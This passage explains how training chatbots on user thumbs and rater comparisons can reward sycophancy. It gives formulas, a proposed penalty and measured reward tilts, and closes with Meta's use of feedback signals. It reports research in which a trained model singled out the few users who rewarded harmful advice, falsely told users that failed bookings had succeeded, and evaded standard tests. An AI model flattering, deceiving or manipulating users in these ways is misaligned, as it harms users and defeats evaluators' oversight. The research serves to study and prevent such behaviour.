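| 1 | 40.5% | 41.4% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 82.5% | 83.9% | 3.5% | 11.0% |

A weak push hardly changes a chatbot that is highly confident in its answer, because a·(1 − a) is close to zero, but a strong push can still change it substantially.

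When the push is strong, the average reward no longer determines whether agreement rises or falls. Agreement rises if the average of e^(κr) is higher among agreeing answers than among correcting ones, and this average depends heavily on rare, very high rewards. Suppose all agreeing answers score 1, while 10% of the corrections score 5 and the rest score 0. Corrections score only 0.5 on average, so a weak push favours agreement. Above a κ of about 0.3, the few excellent corrections give corrections the higher average of e^(κr), and agreement falls. Similarly, a few very well-written flattering answers can make agreement rise as κ grows, even when corrections score higher on average.

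None of this depends on where the reward comes from, so it applies to thumbs as well as to comparisons.

### When biased raters produce a biased reward

The second part of the analysis covers pairwise comparisons. Only pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects the user can show whether raters favour agreement. B is the average, across these pairs, of the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the reward gap in each pair equals its log-odds, so the average gap between agreeing and correcting answers equals B.

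Raters who usually prefer agreement don't necessarily make B positive. Suppose 80% of agreeing answers beat the corrections three times out of four, and the other 20% are so absurd that they win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers win 60% of all these comparisons, but the average log-odds are

0.8 × 1.10 − 0.2 × 4.60 = −0.04

A few crushing defeats outweigh many narrow wins, so a weak push would slightly reduce agreement.

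When raters disagree with each other, the Bradley-Terry model may not fit, and B can then have the wrong sign. Shapira and colleagues construct an example in which B is 0.32 but the fitted reward favours the corrections by 0.07. They also prove a safety margin. If all the observed and fitted win rates in these pairs lie between δ and 1 − δ, and the fitted rates are off by ε on average, the reward favours agreement whenever

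B > ε/(δ·(1 − δ))

With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.02, a B above 0.22 is enough.

Raters may favour agreement because they find it more supportive or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that if the second reason matters, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer. A thumbs signal is the clearest case, because the rater is the user, whose false belief is often the reason for the question.

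### Measuring the tilt

The researchers tested how often rewards favour agreement in practice, using factual questions to which a user adds a wrong guess or a challenge such as "Are you sure?". For each prompt, they generated 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate, then scored them all with public reward models of 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. Agreeing answers had the higher average reward for 30% to 40% of the prompts, and the larger reward models did no better than the smaller ones.

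The tilt also predicted how sycophantic chatbots were. When a chatbot drafted several answers and the one with the highest reward was chosen, drafting more answers increased sycophancy on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and reduced it on the others. A chatbot trained with full reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version it started from.

The 30% to 40% figure should be interpreted with some caution. The instructions affected the tone of the answers as well as their content, so the reward models may have rewarded encouragement more than agreement. In one of the listed prompt templates, the user suggests the correct answer, so agreeing with the user is not a fault. The reward models also scored the correction higher on most prompts, so they do not always favour agreement.

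### The smallest penalty that prevents an increase

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of every answer that endorses a false belief. Let m₁ and m₀ be the averages of e^(κr) among agreeing and correcting answers. The share of agreeing answers after training is then

a·e^(−κλ)·m₁/[a·e^(−κλ)·m₁ + (1 − a)·m₀]

This equals the starting share a when e^(−κλ)·m₁ = m₀, so the required penalty is

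λ = (1/κ)·ln(m₁/m₀)

or zero if training would reduce agreement anyway. If every agreeing answer scores 0.5 too high, λ is 0.5. In the example where a few corrections score 5, it is only 0.21 at κ = 0.2 and zero at κ = 1. Among all the policies that don't increase agreement, this one stays closest to the policy that ordinary training would have produced. It keeps the relative odds of any two agreeing answers, and of any two corrections, as they were.

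The penalty only prevents agreement with false beliefs from increasing, so a chatbot that already agrees with 30% of them will continue to do so. The penalty also requires a detector for false beliefs and for endorsements of them. Endorsement can be subtle, such as when an answer leaves out an inconvenient fact, and training would push the chatbot toward whatever endorsements the detector misses. The researchers haven't trained a chatbot with their exact penalty. They cite earlier work in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy when a system picked the best of several drafts.

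### Targeting the users who reward it

The formulas apply to each prompt separately, and a prompt can contain clues about the user, so a chatbot can learn to treat some people differently from everyone else. Williams, Carroll and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), months before the GPT-4o update. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model by today's standards, with the method from *KTO* on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users.

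In one setting, users asked for support with personal problems, and only 2% rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful behaviour, but still gave the other 98% appropriate advice. Such a change would barely affect an average over all users. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model.

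In another setting, the chatbot learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded, because they couldn't see the error and approved of the good news. When Williams and colleagues used a second model to filter such conversations out of the training data, the chatbot stopped lying and instead talked users out of making the booking. Adding safety data to the training improved the models' scores on standard tests but did little to change the harmful behaviour.

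The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment can't show how many real users would do so. It does show that a small number of such users can be enough to teach a chatbot bad behaviour, provided it can tell who they are.

### How Meta uses thumbs

The March 2026 report by Nie and colleagues on Meta's social chatbots describes a more cautious use of thumbs-up signals. Meta's main reward comes from trained annotators who compare pairs of replies. The researchers found users' reactions noisy even after extensive filtering, and they say how to use them in reinforcement learning is still an open question. They tried five user signals, including love reactions and thumbs-downs, but used only two, the predicted chances that a user gives a thumbs-up and that the user continues the conversation within ten minutes. These predictions help select which replies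 the next version of the model is trained to imitate.

Selection of this kind limits the damage a biased signal can do. Picking the best of N drafts can make any type of answer at most N times as common, however large its reward. If 1% of drafts are flattering and always score highest, picking the best of ten raises their share to 9.6%. Training directly on the rewards has no such limit. But the increases from selection could compound across Meta's successive releases, because each new version could start from the share the last one had reached.

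Meta had one clear failure with its annotator-based rewards. The twelfth version of its model won 70.7% of comparisons with its predecessor according to a reward model trained on user conversations, but only 43.7% according to one trained on internal conversations. In a week-long trial, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%, and the model had started to overuse emojis. Meta concluded that it had optimized too hard for a reward that was unreliable for such replies. It now aims for a win rate of about 60% and treats anything above 65% as a warning.

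Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement, by as much as 19.4% on the same measure. The twelfth version stood out partly because users engaged with it less, but flattery that people enjoy could increase engagement. The share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60% over the fifteen versions, which Nie and colleagues count as an improvement. Their main response metrics cover emojis, needless refusals and preachy tone, but not agreement with false beliefs.
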